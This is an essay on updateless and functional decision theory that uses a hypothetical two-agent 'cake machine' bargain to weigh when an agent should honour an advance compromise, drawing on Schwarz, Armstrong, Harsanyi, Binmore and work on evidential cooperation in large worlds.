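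The bet resembles the cake machine more than Bomb does, because the chances are even and the loss is small compared with the possible gain. Someone who rejects the left box in Bomb might well think that agent 1 should send its cake. But the premise as stated makes no exception for terrible losses. A defender who wants to keep the bargain and avoid the bomb has to say how large a loss must be to cancel the plan, and the expected utilities in advance don't provide that threshold.

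In Bomb and Schwarz's blackmail case, the updateless policy rarely turns out badly. The cake machine also lacks this feature, which makes agent 1's position harder to defend. In Bomb, a person whose policy is to take the left box will almost never see a bomb there, because she sees one only if the predictor makes a mistake. Some defenders have even suggested that if she does see one, she is probably the predictor's simulation rather than a real person in danger. Agent 1 can't use either defense, because nobody simulated it and agents who keep the early compromise end up on the losing side half the time.

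Another variation on Omega's game gives a better argument for looking at policies. Omega tosses a coin and asks for $100 however it lands. It then pays $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would also have paid had the coin landed the other way. An agent with a policy of always paying gains $9,900 whichever way the coin lands, and one that always refuses gets nothing. So an agent that ignores the outcome the coin ruled out can end up with less money in the actual world. However, an agent that sees its choices after heads and after tails as linked has an ordinary reason to pay, since paying brings it $9,900 in the actual world. Agent 1 gets nothing in the actual world for sending its vanilla, so this game doesn't show that it should.

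### How to keep score

Each side claims that its agents do better. Yudkowsky and Soares judge a pattern of behaviour by how good it is for the agent, so they point to the people who get a million dollars from the transparent boxes. Schwarz points out that someone who has already received a blackmail threat does much better by following causal decision theory. So does someone who is looking at the two boxes, whether the right one is full or empty.

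A reader of Schwarz's post objected that the comparison is unfair. With a perfect predictor, an FDT agent never faces the blackmailer, and with an imperfect one it does so too rarely for the losses to outweigh the gains. In a January 2019 comment, Schwarz replied that he had meant all his predictors to be fallible, so the bad cases are possible. He agreed that selfish FDT agents often do better than selfish causal agents on average across a population. But he thought a somewhat more adequate test was which theory gives better results across a wide range of decision problems, no matter how those problems came about. He added that he couldn't prove this.

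In the cake machine example, the result depends heavily on the test. The table compares a version of agent 1 that keeps the early compromise with one that always keeps its own cake.

| What the score counts | Always keeps its own cake | Keeps the early compromise |
|---|---|---|
| The vanilla day only, with agent 2 keeping the compromise | 1 | 0 |
| The average over both flavours, with agent 2 keeping the compromise in either case | 2.7 | 2.2 |
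| The average over both flavours, with both agents choosing alike | 1.5 | 2.2 |

Schwarz's preferred test corresponds to the top row. He also discusses an engineer who wants to build an agent that will get the most utility over its lifetime, and he agrees that it makes sense to consider how the agent's dispositions affect the problems it will face. But the middle row applies to an engineer who builds only agent 1 and has no influence over agent 2, and that engineer would build an agent that goes back on the bargain. The early compromise gives the best result only in the bottom row, which also counts what other agents do because they reason in the same way.

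Schwarz objects to this feature of FDT with a case he calls Procreation. A man is deciding whether to have children. He is certain that having them would make his life miserable, but he would rather be miserable than not exist. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If following FDT meant not having children, he would probably not exist, so under FDT he should have them. Schwarz concludes that FDT agents have much worse lives than causal agents in this case, and he sees no meaningful statistical sense in which they do better.

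The early compromise resembles Procreation more than blackmail. A blackmailer responds to a prediction about the victim, so a disposition to refuse protects the victim. Agent 2, like the father in Procreation, predicts nothing. It matters only because it reasons the same way as Agent 1. An important difference from Procreation is that the man already exists and has nothing more to gain from his father's decision, whereas on day one each cake agent stands to gain from the other's.

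*Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* defends counting such links. If someone predicts that a calculator will answer 76 to 34 + 42, the person and the calculator both depend on the function of addition. Likewise, an agent and its predictor both depend on the agent's decision procedure. Extended to the two cake agents, this argument supports the bottom row over the middle one, but it doesn't support either over the top row, since agent 1 already knows that the machine makes vanilla. So someone could accept that the agents choose alike and still refuse to count the strawberry case.

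Yudkowsky and Soares try to settle the matter by considering only fair problems, in which the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves, or would have behaved, in the dilemma at hand. They claim that FDT does at least as well as its rivals in these problems. The restriction excludes cases where someone sets out to punish FDT agents, since no theory can protect its users against that kind of treatment. But Schwarz replies that the claim is true only on a reading of "depends" tailored to FDT. Causal theorists would say that the usual predictor problems are unfair, since the outcome also depends on what is already in the boxes. The theorems in *Understanding Trust* rely on the same kind of fairness assumption, so they can't settle which test is right either.

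This leaves agent 1 without a neutral reason to send its cake. Both sides can agree that, judged before the news, a pair of agents who keep the bargain will do better on average than a pair who don't. They can also agree that, after the news, sending the cake brings agent 1 nothing. They disagree about which of these facts should guide the choice, and comparing scores can't settle this, because each way of scoring already assumes an answer.

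### Loyalty to a past self

A defender can also give up the claim that decision theory tells agent 1 to send its cake. On the commitment reading, decision theory is about which act has the best consequences given what the agent knows, and one keeps the bargain out of loyalty to one's past self. Almost everyone agrees that in cases like blackmail it would be good to bind oneself before the threat arrived, if one could. So it would be good to make a single general commitment now to do whatever one would have wanted to bind oneself to do. People do something like this on a small scale when they resolve in the evening to get up early and then do so, even though by morning they would rather stay in bed.

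If agent 1 made such a commitment before day one, it is already bound, and the argument no longer needs the premise about acting as if bound. The agent sends its vanilla for the same reason it would have kept a promise. This is an advantage because someone who agrees with Parfit about rationality can still recommend becoming an agent that keeps its bargains.

The commitment reading gives an agent less reason to keep the bargain if it never made the general commitment. Such an agent has no resolution to break, and it made no promise to agent 2, with whom it has never communicated. The only remaining reason is that its past self would have wanted it to send the cake. Someone who accepts time-slice rationality will see this as the wish of a different decision-maker with less information. The case also differs from a promise to another person, who can release the one who made it. Here the past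 self is no longer around to ask, and the present self would release itself at once.

The agent also weighs loyalty against other things it cares about. If agent 1 values loyalty at more than 1 unit of cake, it will send its vanilla, but it can still refuse to burn to death to save $100. This fits many people's reactions to the two cases better than a premise that makes no exceptions. But the agent then keeps the bargain only when its loss is smaller than the value it places on loyalty, so two agents who knew this about each other on day one could count on the bargain only for losses below that limit.

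## Which earlier point of view should count

Agent 1's past selves would not all have wanted it to send the vanilla. One that thought the two flavours equally likely would have chosen the early compromise, but one that had already heard a rumour about vanilla might have preferred the late compromise, or none at all. So if the agent appeals to what it would have chosen in advance, it has to specify how far in advance.

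### How even the odds have to be

Let $p$ be the probability, at some earlier moment, that an agent will be the favoured one. The arithmetic is the same as for the share of strawberry machines. The agent expects $1 + p$ without a compromise, $4.4p$ from the early compromise and $1.2(1 + p)$ from the late one. It prefers the early compromise to none if $p$ is above about 0.294, and to the late one if $p$ is above 0.375.

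The other agent is the favoured one with probability $1 - p$, so it prefers the early compromise to the late one only if $p$ is below 0.625. Both agents therefore prefer the early compromise only when $p$ is between 0.375 and 0.625.

With a taste ratio $t$ and a transfer factor $m$ smaller than $t$, the two lower limits become $1/(1 + mt)$ and $m/(t + m)$. If each agent likes its favourite flavour ten times as much as the other, $p$ can be anywhere between about 0.11 and 0.89. If it likes its favourite only one and a half times as much, the range shrinks to between 0.44 and 0.56. The odds can be more uneven when the agents stand to gain more from a plan made in advance.

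Very uneven odds rule out equal weights, but other plans remain possible. Suppose agent 1 has a one in four chance of being the favoured agent. Equal weights would give it 1.1 on average, less than the 1.25 it could expect without a compromise. The agents could instead agree that if the machine makes vanilla, agent 1 sends its cake and agent 2 rolls a die, keeping its cake on a one or a two and sending it otherwise. If the machine makes strawberry, agent 1 keeps its cake and agent 2 sends its cake. Agent 1 then expects 1.7 and agent 2 expects 2.3, compared with 1.5 and 2.1 under the late compromise. Once they learn that the flavour is vanilla, agent 1 can expect only 0.8, so the unlucky agent must accept a loss under this plan too. The choice of an earlier moment can therefore change the terms of the bargain as well as whether an agent should keep it.

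### Three moments and three verdicts

In the original example, the two flavours are equally likely until the announcement. Suppose instead that the manufacturer picks the flavour by looking up a distant digit of pi, with strawberry for odd and vanilla for even. When the two agents first understand the case for being updateless, both have already read a rough calculation that puts an even digit at twice as likely as an odd one. Just before the buttons arrive, they read a better calculation that puts the probability of an even digit at 90 percent. The table shows what agent 1 expects from each arrangement at three moments.

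| Moment from which agent 1 judges | Chance of strawberry | No compromise | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before it knew anything about the digit | 1/2 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| When it first understood updatelessness | 1/3 | 1.33 | 1.47 | 1.6 |
| Just before the news | 1/10 | 1.1 | 0.44 | 1.32 |

Agent 1 ranks the early compromise highest at the first of these moments. At the second, agent 1 prefers the late compromise to it, and at the third, agent 1 would rather have no compromise than the early one. Agent 2 ranks the early compromise highest at all three, so the two agree on it only if they judge from the point of view they had before they knew anything about the digit.

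Agent 1 would send its vanilla cake under either compromise. Which compromise it chooses affects what it can expect from agent 2, assuming that agent 2 judges from the same moment. But if the early compromise is the only bargain available, agent 1 should keep the cake if it judges from just before the news, and send it if it judges from either of the earlier moments.

Judging from the last moment before the news has the advantage of using beliefs the agent really held, based on as much information as it could have without knowing the outcome. But news often arrives in pieces. If the forecasts had risen from 50 percent to 90 and then to 99.9, the agent would have practically known the flavour just before the announcement, so judging from that moment would hardly differ from updating. To avoid this, the agent needs a way to decide which report counts as the news.

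CLR mentions the moment when someone first understood decision theory well enough to see the benefits of being updateless. From then on, an agent able to bind itself would have had a reason to do so. Armstrong (2017), in *Acausal trade*, defends a similar cut-off. He imagines an agent that understands how its choices correlate with other choices but still decides as a causal reasoner does. If it had time to think about the counterfactual mugging beforehand, it would have rewritten itself into an agent that pays. But if it first thinks about the problem when Omega tells it that the coin came up tails, Armstrong sees no reason for it to ignore that fact. He thinks it was lucky to learn the result before committing itself and would gain nothing by paying.

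This cut-off makes an agent's obligations depend on the order in which it learned things. Suppose the rough calculation about pi came out in April. An agent that read about decision theory in March would judge from even odds, while one that read about it in May would not, even if they had the same goals and the same buttons. If the two shared a machine, they might settle on different compromises. An agent also knows less at an earlier moment, and may not even have thought of a possibility that later matters. To address this, *Open-minded updatelessness* proposes that agents revise their prior when they become aware of new possibilities.

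### Before the sums are done

An ordinary prior assigns probability one to every mathematical truth, so an agent with one would know every digit of pi from the start. To judge from the point of view it had before it knew a digit, the agent needs a logical prior, which treats mathematical facts as uncertain until the agent has worked them out. For a compromise between value systems, CLR describes the logical prior as a prior over how much each system can benefit, but admits that it does not understand what that would be.

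A logical prior has the advantage of not depending on when somebody happened to read a report. But an agent using one would have to ignore facts that it can easily check. Armstrong imagines a counterfactual mugging that depends on whether 17 × 19 = 323 instead of on a coin. The agent could commit itself to paying Omega before it has done the multiplication, while it is still uncertain, but Armstrong thinks it should obviously do the multiplication first. He says the same about questions on a favourite book that a person can answer after a little thought.

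The agent also needs arithmetic to choose a policy. To find out that the early compromise is better than the late one, it has to compare 0.5 × 4.4 with 0.5 × 3.6, and it can't do this from a point of view that includes no knowledge of multiplication. So even with a logical prior, the agent has to distinguish the calculations it may use from the digit of pi it must ignore.

*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* proposes using computing time to set the earlier point of view. The agent first briefly runs a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them the longer it runs. The agent uses the resulting probabilities to choose a policy, which specifies how to act on what the inductor finds in a longer run. This gives the agent a definite early point of view from which it can still learn, and it handles several problems that seem to call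 for a logical prior. But it isn't clear how long the first run should be. A slightly longer one might make an even digit twice as likely as an odd one, and agent 1 would then prefer the late compromise. The post also expresses doubt that the method offers the kind of insight one would want from a real solution.

### Someone always has a hunch

In the example with pi, the agents can go back to a moment of complete ignorance. CLR doubts that parties with different values ever had such a moment, unless they resort to a logical prior. Even someone who has hardly thought about how to advance various goals probably has a rough idea whether an updateless compromise would favour her own. If so, the parties have no true original position in which none of them could guess whom the compromise would favour.

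The limits on $p$ show that the parties don't have to be completely ignorant of which agent will be favoured when they have a lot to gain. In the cake example, both would still prefer the early compromise if agent 1 thought it had a 40 percent chance of being the favoured agent. With a taste ratio of 10, both would prefer it even if that chance were 15 percent.

But a party with rare goals that outsiders struggle to understand might reasonably put its chances below any of these limits. Hunches can also weaken the correlation between the parties, since a party that commits because it expects to win can't count on the others to commit for the same reason.

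Despite its doubts, CLR suggests that a person could make a modest commitment now. If further reflection shows that it would have been rational to bind herself, she will act as if she had already done so. Defenders of loyalty to a past self recommend a similar general commitment, but this one requires nothing of her if reflection shows that she never had a good reason to bind herself. It suits someone who suspects that the updateless argument has some merit and worries about learning too much before she has made up her mind.

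Postponing the choice of an earlier moment doesn't settle it. If agent 1 reflects after hearing about vanilla, it will find that binding itself to the early compromise would have been rational before it knew anything about the digit of pi, but irrational just before the news. By then it has an interest in which moment counts, since it would rather judge from the latest one, while agent 2 would rather judge from the earliest. The agents could prevent this dispute by specifying the moment in their resolution, but then they would already need a view about which one is right.

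### Not knowing who one is

If we have a hunch at every real moment, we could still get even odds by pretending not to know who we are. The philosopher Okasha recounts that Harsanyi, in two papers from the 1950s, imagined a "sympathetic, impartial observer" who chooses between social arrangements without knowing which member of society she will be. If she thinks she is equally likely to be anyone, she will choose the arrangement with the highest average utility.

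Suppose everyone has always known that the cake machine makes vanilla. An observer with an even chance of being either agent expects 2.2 from the early compromise and 1.8 from the late one, just as agent 1 did on day one in the original example, so she also prefers the early compromise. But she is uncertain about which agent she will be, not about the flavour.

The observer also needs a common scale for the two agents' utilities, which agent 1 did not need on day one. If agent 1's utility counted double, the observer would expect 2.4 from the late compromise and still only 2.2 from the early one. Binmore (2007) stresses in *The Origins of Fair Play* that people cannot use this device unless they can say whether it is better to be Adam in one situation or Eve in another. He thinks that people learn such comparisons by unconsciously imitating those around them whom they admire. Agents that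 have never communicated would have no shared culture to learn them from.

Even with a common scale, the choice made in ignorance depends on the decision rule. The philosopher John Rawls also asked what people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", but he held that a rational person would choose whatever was best for the least well-off member of society. The worse-off cake agent gets 1.2 under the late compromise, 1 without a compromise and 0 under the early one, so Rawls's rule ranks the early compromise last.

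Harsanyi's approach can also have consequences that many people would reject. *Egalitarianism against the Veil of Ignorance* adds information and a neutrality axiom to his argument to derive a single rule for distributing resources, and finds that the rule would take resources away from disabled people. Someone who thinks this is unjust may be less impressed that an impartial observer would choose the early compromise, which leaves agent 1 with nothing because agent 1 enjoys vanilla less.

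An agent that treats its own values as unknown also has no utility function with which to rank policies. Harsanyi's observer solves this by caring about whichever person she turns out to be. This is a reasonable way to think about impartial morality, but agent 1 cares only about its own cake. The argument for keeping the bargain was supposed to show that such an agent had reason, by its own standards, to agree in advance. By those standards, agent 1 never had a reason to count agent 2's enjoyment as if it might be its own.

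Binmore makes a related distinction between a veil of uncertainty and a veil of ignorance. Behind a veil of uncertainty, Adam and Eve go out separately to look for food, and neither knows who will find any. Each has a good reason to agree to share, because each might really be the unlucky one. The cake agents are in the same position on day one. Behind a veil of ignorance, Adam and Eve must each pretend that they could turn out to be either person, even though each knows who they are and can't become the other.

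Binmore thinks the gap between the two may be smaller than it looks. People want different things when tired and hungry than when well fed, so planning for bad luck already involves imagining oneself with other wants. In his view, humans probably first insured one another against hunger within families and later came to treat strangers as a sort of kin. This might explain why people find the veil of ignorance natural, but it doesn't give agent 1 a real chance of having been agent 2.

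The example of the two brothers and the pizza requires both veils. Neither brother knew in the morning which of them would be hungrier by dinner, so they could have insured each other against hunger. But if one likes pizza more because of his genes, they could never have insured against that, since neither existed before his genes were fixed.

### When the loser asks for a new toss

A person who steps out from behind the veil may find that she got the worse place. In a comment printed with Binmore's lecture, the economist Robert Sugden explains that Binmore, unlike Harsanyi and Rawls, gives her the right to demand that everyone repeat the exercise.

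Ślepowroński's *Fairness, Game Theory and Public Policy. The Case of Ken Binmore* describes a "game of life", which covers people's everyday dealings and has rules as binding as the laws of physics. Between its rounds, people can play a "game of morals", in which anyone may appeal to the original position and negotiate a new arrangement. The rules of the game of morals are not binding, so people follow them only when they want to.

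Suppose the cake agents could make such appeals, that a unit of utility counts equally for both, and that they measure their gains against having no compromise. With vanilla, the early compromise gives agent 1 a gain of −1 and agent 2 a gain of 2.4. A new draw of places would give agent 1 an expected gain of 0.7, so it asks for one, and asks again whenever it loses. Only an arrangement with equal gains would give neither agent a reason to appeal. The agents could achieve this if agent 2 always sent its cake and agent 1 sent its own 16 times out of 17. Each would then gain about 0.26. This arrangement is very close to the late compromise, which gives agent 1 a gain of 0.2 and agent 2 a gain of 0.4.

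According to Binmore, whether the original position leads to a utilitarian or an egalitarian result depends on enforcement. If an outside agency enforces the agreement, people will choose the arrangement with the largest total utility. If nothing enforces it, they will end up with equal gains, after adjusting for how much each person's utility counts. He complains that Harsanyi and Rawls both invented an enforcer, which Harsanyi called "moral commitment" and Rawls called "natural duty", and he denies that theorists are entitled to do this.

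Rawls discussed the "strains of commitment", his name for the difficulty of honouring an agreement that has turned out badly for oneself. Binmore thinks Rawls should have given this concern more weight. If every arrangement agreed behind the veil had to be self-policing, Rawls could have reached a broadly egalitarian conclusion without giving up orthodox decision theory.

An agent that can really bind itself doesn't need an invented enforcer. If both cake agents bound themselves on day one, agent 1 might still wish for a new toss after hearing about vanilla, but it would send its cake anyway. Binmore's objection therefore doesn't apply to the early compromise between such agents, though it applies fully to an agent that has not bound itself and only believes it ought to act as if it had. Binmore would call this relying on "moral commitment" and ask what makes the agent keep its word.

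### Insurance against never having existed

Armstrong argues against agreements that would have to precede the agent's own existence, because an agent can bind itself only once it exists. He imagines Omega telling someone that there was a 50 percent chance that a person with radically different and stupid values would have been born in her place. A supporter of the veil of ignorance might say that she should do something for those values, as the other person would have done for hers.

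The case for doing so resembles the one for the millionaire and the beggar. On the same figures, if whoever is born has 100 units of money and splits it equally between the sets of values, the average for each set, judged from before the birth, rises from 5 to about 7.07.

This works only for values that others can promote in a world where the person who holds them doesn't exist. If she wants great paintings to exist, the other person could pay for some, but if she cares only about her own meals, nobody can do anything for her if she was never born.

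Armstrong objects that the insurance always comes too late. The agent knows which values she has from the first moment she exists, and sharing would lower the utility she gets from her money from 10 to 7.07. In the counterfactual mugging, an ordinary agent has good reason to commit early to paying, because it might still win. But no one is ever waiting to find out whether she will exist, so if she has not accepted the deal, she will never have this kind of reason to change her mind.

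Armstrong allows some exceptions. If someone had simulated both possible people before either existed and let them negotiate, the simulations would have had reason to agree. A person who wasn't sure whether she was such a simulation might therefore gain by honouring the deal. She could also gain from honouring it if a large network of agents had committed themselves to the deal and enforced it on others. And if every possible world were real, someone who cared about worlds where she was never born could trade with their inhabitants. Armstrong regards this case as no different from trade with distant parts of our own world, where the other party actually exists.

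A defender of the updateless rule can reply that Armstrong is asking whether the deal benefits an agent that already exists, while the rule selects only the policy that is best under the prior. The rule allows that prior to cover worlds in which the agent was never born. The defender can say this consistently, but only by giving up the most persuasive reason for adopting the rule, that an agent with a free choice would want to become updateless. An agent that can choose already exists and has values, so it would have reason to insure itself against the flavour of the next machine, but no such reason to insure against having been somebody else.

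In the cake machine case, it therefore matters which fact was uncertain. If the agents existed before anyone knew the flavour, agent 1 could have committed to the early compromise when it expected 2.2 from it. If the machine had always made vanilla and only the agents' tastes were a matter of chance, agent 1 would never have expected more than 0 from that compromise.

### People and agents that can bind themselves

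The ability to bind oneself removes the strains of commitment and the demand for a new toss, because the agent will keep its word however much it regrets giving it. It doesn't help with the other objections. An agent that can rewrite itself still has to do so at a particular time, when it already has values and perhaps a hunch about how they will fare. CLR's objection about the original position therefore applies to it too, although the agent could reduce the problem by binding itself before it learned much. Armstrong's objection also applies, and binding itself early wouldn't reduce that problem.

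CLR is sceptical that people can or should try to reason in updateless terms when the occasion for committing themselves has passed, or when they would struggle to reconstruct it. Someone asking what probability she would have assigned to her values ten years ago must rely on memory, and she already knows how things turned out. An artificial agent could record its probabilities and look them up later. A person could similarly write down her estimates before looking into which values are easy to advance, but few people will have done so.

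Armstrong says that humans don't have to honour agreements from before they existed. Even if there were some abstract reason for an ideal agent to do so, humans are not ideal agents of that kind. He thinks the same is true of any agents that humans create.

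## Would the other party have kept its side?

Even if agent 1 judges from its day-one perspective, it has reason to send its vanilla only if agent 2 would have sent its cake had the machine made strawberry. If agent 2 would have kept its cake, agent 1 is giving up a unit of utility for nothing. Agent 1 can't find out what agent 2 would have done, because the machine made vanilla.

### Two correlations

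If the agents think alike, agent 1's choice on day two is evidence both about what agent 2 is doing now and about what agent 2 would have done if it had lost. Only the evidence about what agent 2 would have done supports the early compromise.

The actual agent 2 likes vanilla, so it keeps its cake whether it follows the early compromise or ignores it. Agent 1 therefore gets no cake in return for sending its own, however closely their choices are linked. It also can't check whether agent 2 is loyal to the compromise, since a loyal agent 2 and a selfish one press the same button.

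A link between agent 1 and the actual agent 2 can support the late compromise, in which both agents send their cake. Suppose that each agent, by sending, raises the probability that the other sends by $c$. Agent 1 gives up 1 unit of utility for an expected gain of $1.2c$, and agent 2 gives up 2 units for an expected gain of $2.4c$. Both come out ahead if $c$ is above 5/6 (about 0.83). Neither agent has to be updateless, because both send their cake in the actual world.

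Under the early compromise, the other half of the exchange happens only if the machine makes strawberry. An updateful agent that has seen vanilla gives that possibility no weight, so even a perfect link with the losing agent 2 wouldn't change its decision. An updateless agent still gives the possibility weight, but it has to consider how strong the link is.

### How strong the link has to be

The calculation below applies the updateless rule to Oesterheld's numbers and does not appear in his paper. Suppose the two flavours were equally likely. Let $q$ be the probability that agent 2 would have sent its cake as the loser if agent 1 sends its vanilla now, and let $r$ be the same probability if agent 1 refuses. With strawberry, agent 1 keeps its own cake, worth 2, and gets another 2.4 if agent 2 sends. Under the prior, the two policies are worth

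$$\text{send: } \tfrac12 \cdot 0 + \tfrac12(2 + 2.4q) = 1 + 1.2q,$$

$$\text{refuse: } \tfrac12 \cdot 1 + \tfrac12(2 + 2.4r) = 1.5 + 1.2r.$$

Sending is better if $1.2(q - r) > 0.5$, which means that $q - r$ must be above 5/12, or about 0.42.

| What agent 2 would have done as the loser | $q$ | $r$ | Value of sending | Value of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly what agent 1 does | 1 | 0 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
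| Sent half the time, but only if agent 1 sends | 0.5 | 0 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| Usually sent, and more often if agent 1 sends | 0.9 | 0.6 | 2.08 | 2.22 |
| Sent whatever agent 1 does | 1 | 1 | 2.2 | 2.7 |

Whether agent 1 has reason to send its cake depends on how much agent 2's choice would have varied with its own. If agent 2 would have sent its cake in any case, agent 1 has no reason to send its own. Even an unreliable partner can give agent 1 a reason, if that partner is more likely to have sent its cake when agent 1 sends. For example, if agent 1 thinks there is a 42 percent chance that agent 2 reasons exactly as it does, and that otherwise their choices are unrelated, then sending its cake raises the probability it assigns to agent 2 having done the same by 42 percentage points, compared with not sending.

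The same figure came up on day one, when agent 1 was deciding whether to bind itself. The two agents were then in identical positions, so whatever persuaded one would probably persuade the other. On day two, agent 1 knows that it has lost and has to estimate how agent 2 would have reacted if it had learned that it had lost instead.

The threshold is $1/(mt)$, where $t$ is the taste ratio and $m$ is the transfer factor. If each agent likes its favourite flavour ten times as much as the other, a difference of just over 8 percentage points is enough. In the counterfactual mugging, the agent risks $100 for $10,000, so Omega's probability of paying only has to be more than 1 percentage point higher for an agent who would hand over the money.

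### Hunches and rival ideas of fairness

The link between the parties' decisions is close to perfect in Oesterheld's example, where the agents reason alike and losing with vanilla mirrors losing with strawberry. The link is weaker when the parties' situations differ in ways that affect their reasoning.

CLR lists many differences between parties that could matter. Some parties would have to change their plans more than others to take part, or have already put more effort into their current plans. Some have goals that are easy to advance or easy for outsiders to understand. Some are more likely to come across the idea of such a compromise, perhaps because their goals already conflict with other people's and they often think about cooperation.

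Knowing which side one is on is itself such a difference. A winner can endorse the early compromise at no cost, so its endorsement is poor evidence about losers. An agent that expects to win also has more reason to endorse it beforehand. If an agent gives itself a probability $p$ of being favoured, the condition for sending becomes

$$q - r > \frac{1-p}{2.4p}.$$

Suppose agent 1 has a 60 percent chance of being favoured and agent 2 a 40 percent chance. Agent 1 then needs a link of at least 0.28 to accept the early compromise, and agent 2 needs at least 0.63. With a perfect link, both would still accept it over no compromise. If the link is 0.5 for both, agent 1 accepts and agent 2 refuses. But once agent 1 sees that it accepts only because of its better odds, its acceptance is no longer good evidence about agent 2. The link then falls below 0.5, perhaps far enough that agent 1 also has no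 reason to accept.

Making both agents updateless doesn't remove this problem, since agents with different priors may settle on different policies or different ideas of a fair bargain. Suppose both agents faithfully carry out a bargain, but agent 1 follows the early compromise while agent 2 follows the late one, which it thinks is fair. Each sends its cake when it is the loser. When favoured, agent 2 still sends its cake, but agent 1 keeps its own. With even odds, agent 1 averages 2.8 and agent 2 only 1.2, less than the 1.5 it would get without any compromise.

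The result can be worse when the parties need an explicit agreement. In Armstrong's game with the aircraft carrier, neither player gets anything unless they agree, so if one has committed to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and the other to letting whoever has the offer take the ship, both get nothing. If an agent's prior makes it confident that others will give way, its best policy may be to insist on a large share, and two such agents will never reach a deal.

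### Following a different rule from the one in mind

An agent can also misidentify the rule it is itself following, which is called superrationalizing. This is especially easy in an updateless compromise because the agent gives up nothing until it loses. It might sincerely accept equal weights on day one, keep its cake whenever it is favoured, and find a flaw in the argument only when it has to send its cake away. Its actual rule is to keep its cake in every case. Agents who reason as it does will do the same, so it should have expected 1.5 on day one, not 2.2.

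CLR describes a similar problem for people who roll dice to decide whose goals to help. Someone who would refuse to honor an unwelcome and very unlikely result, such as five sixes in a row, has not really adopted the lottery. She also cannot expect similar people to honor the unlikely result when it would benefit her.

A sincere sacrifice can also be evidence that agents elsewhere follow a rule that won't benefit the person making the sacrifice. CLR imagines a value system called Complicatedism, whose supporters gain nothing from the projects that most others favour. They work on one of these projects anyway, expecting equally conscientious agents elsewhere to help Complicatedism. But they never check whether they are unusually well placed to help some other rare set of goals. In practice, their rule is to work on whatever is most obviously popular, and agents who follow that rule will never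 help Complicatedism.

Agent 1's reason for sending its vanilla therefore matters as well as the act. If it sends the vanilla because one unit of utility seems too small to matter, it gains evidence only about agents who would also accept a small loss, and agent 2 might not have considered sending the strawberry a small loss.

### Making an exception for oneself

The best reply to these doubts is that refusing is evidence that others will refuse too. Oesterheld considers a player in the donation game, Dennis, who would like everyone to follow the rule "cooperate, unless your name is Dennis". Dennis wants the exception because he would benefit from others' cooperation without having to cooperate himself, not because of his name. Another player, Dana, has the same kind of reason to exempt herself, so by making the exception, Dennis makes it more likely that others do so too.

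Agent 1 might similarly want to keep the bargain unless the machine makes vanilla. The matching rule for agent 2 is to keep it unless the machine makes strawberry. Both rules amount to keeping the bargain unless one loses, so if agent 1 refuses for this reason, it should expect that agent 2 would have refused too, which makes $r$ low. This argument is convincing when the agents' positions are symmetric, but weaker when one agent has an excuse that the other lacks, such as poor odds from the start.

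Oesterheld also asks whether a link could be negative, so that one agent's cooperation makes another's less likely. He finds this implausible because most people, on hearing that a randomly chosen agent had cooperated, would slightly raise their estimate of how many others do. Widespread negative links are also impossible in a large group, since if A always does the opposite of B, and B the opposite of C, then A and C always do the same. This argument doesn't rule out a negative link when there are only two agents.

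With three or more parties, leaving somebody out can pay. Finnveden, in *Asymmetric ECL*, gives a game with three players, each of whom has a button:

| Button | Player i | Player j | Player k |
|---|---|---|---|
| i's | −$1 | +$3 | −$1 |
| j's | +$3 | −$1 | −$1 |
| k's | +$1 | +$1 | −$1 |

If only i and j press their buttons, they gain $2 each and k loses $2. If all three press, i and j gain $3 each and k loses $3. The total gain is then only $3, so even if the players paid one another, i and j could not keep at least $2 each while k lost nothing. Player i would therefore rather follow a rule that benefits j and ignores k. If this makes j more likely to do the same, i gets everything it wants without including k. The cake machine case has no additional party to leave out, but in a compromise among many value systems, one that is hard to help could be left out as k is.

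### Describing the choice more abstractly

Whether two choices correspond depends on how one describes them. In Oesterheld's example, Anna hurts her right arm and bandages it with her left hand. If Bob hurts his left arm, people understand that the matching act is to treat his own injury, so he should use his right hand to bandage his left arm, not copy Anna by bandaging his right. Oesterheld admits that no precise method exists for finding such matches, and compares this to the difficulty of identifying the maxim behind an act in Kant's ethics.

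CLR answers its own list of differences in the same way, by pointing to the general problem of compromise that all the parties share. Finnveden describes a procedure they might all use to solve it. An agent looks for a joint plan that assigns an action to everyone. Each party must expect to do better by following the procedure than by just pursuing its own goals. The plan should also be Pareto optimal, share the gains fairly, and be one that others are likely to find. Because the procedure doesn't mention anyone's particular circumstances, one agent's decision to follow it could be good evidence that others follow it too.

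In one of his examples, Alice can pay $1 to give Bob $5, while Bob can transfer any sum to Alice. If either follows the procedure, the other becomes 50 percentage points more likely to follow it. Under a plan in which Bob transfers $2.33, each has an expected gain of about $0.17. Following the plan costs Alice $1 and raises the amount she can expect from Bob by half of $2.33, or about $1.17. It costs Bob $2.33 and raises the amount he can expect from Alice by half of $5, or $2.50.

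More generally, let $c_{AB}$ be the influence Alice believes her choice has on Bob's, measured as an increase in probability, and $c_{BA}$ the influence Bob believes he has on hers. The plan costs them $l_A$ and $l_B$ and brings them $g_A$ and $g_B$. If at least one of them can adjust how much help to give, a deal that benefits both exists whenever

$$c_{AB}\,c_{BA}\cdot\frac{g_B}{l_A}\cdot\frac{g_A}{l_B} > 1.$$

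The two agents' influences can differ. Judged from day one with even odds, each cake agent expects to give up 0.5 and to provide 1.2, so the product of their influences must be above about 0.17. If they are equal, each must be above 5/12, as before. Suppose agent 1 has an influence of 0.3 and agent 2 has one of 0.8. Agent 1 would reject the early compromise, but both would gain from a plan in which agent 1 sends its cake only 60 percent of the time when it loses and agent 2 sends its cake every time it loses.

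Finnveden also considers a world with many agents on each side. Some make paperclips and others make staples, and the paperclip makers can produce six staples for every paperclip they give up. If each side influences the other by only 10 percentage points, a single pair has no deal, because 0.1 × 0.1 × 6 = 0.06, which is less than 1. With huge numbers of agents, as in the world full of cake machines, the deal depends on how strong the influence between groups is relative to the influence within them. If influence within each group is 20 percentage points, the calculation becomes (0.1/0.2) × (0.1/0.2) × 6 = 1.5, and a deal exists.

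DiGiovanni's *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding* (2025) sketches a model of decision-making in which agents plausibly correlate much more with those who share their values than with those who don't. In Finnveden's example, the deal would fail if the links between the groups were 40 percent as strong as those within them, because 0.4 × 0.4 × 6 is 0.96, which is less than 1. Finnveden expects agents generally to have more influence over those more like them.

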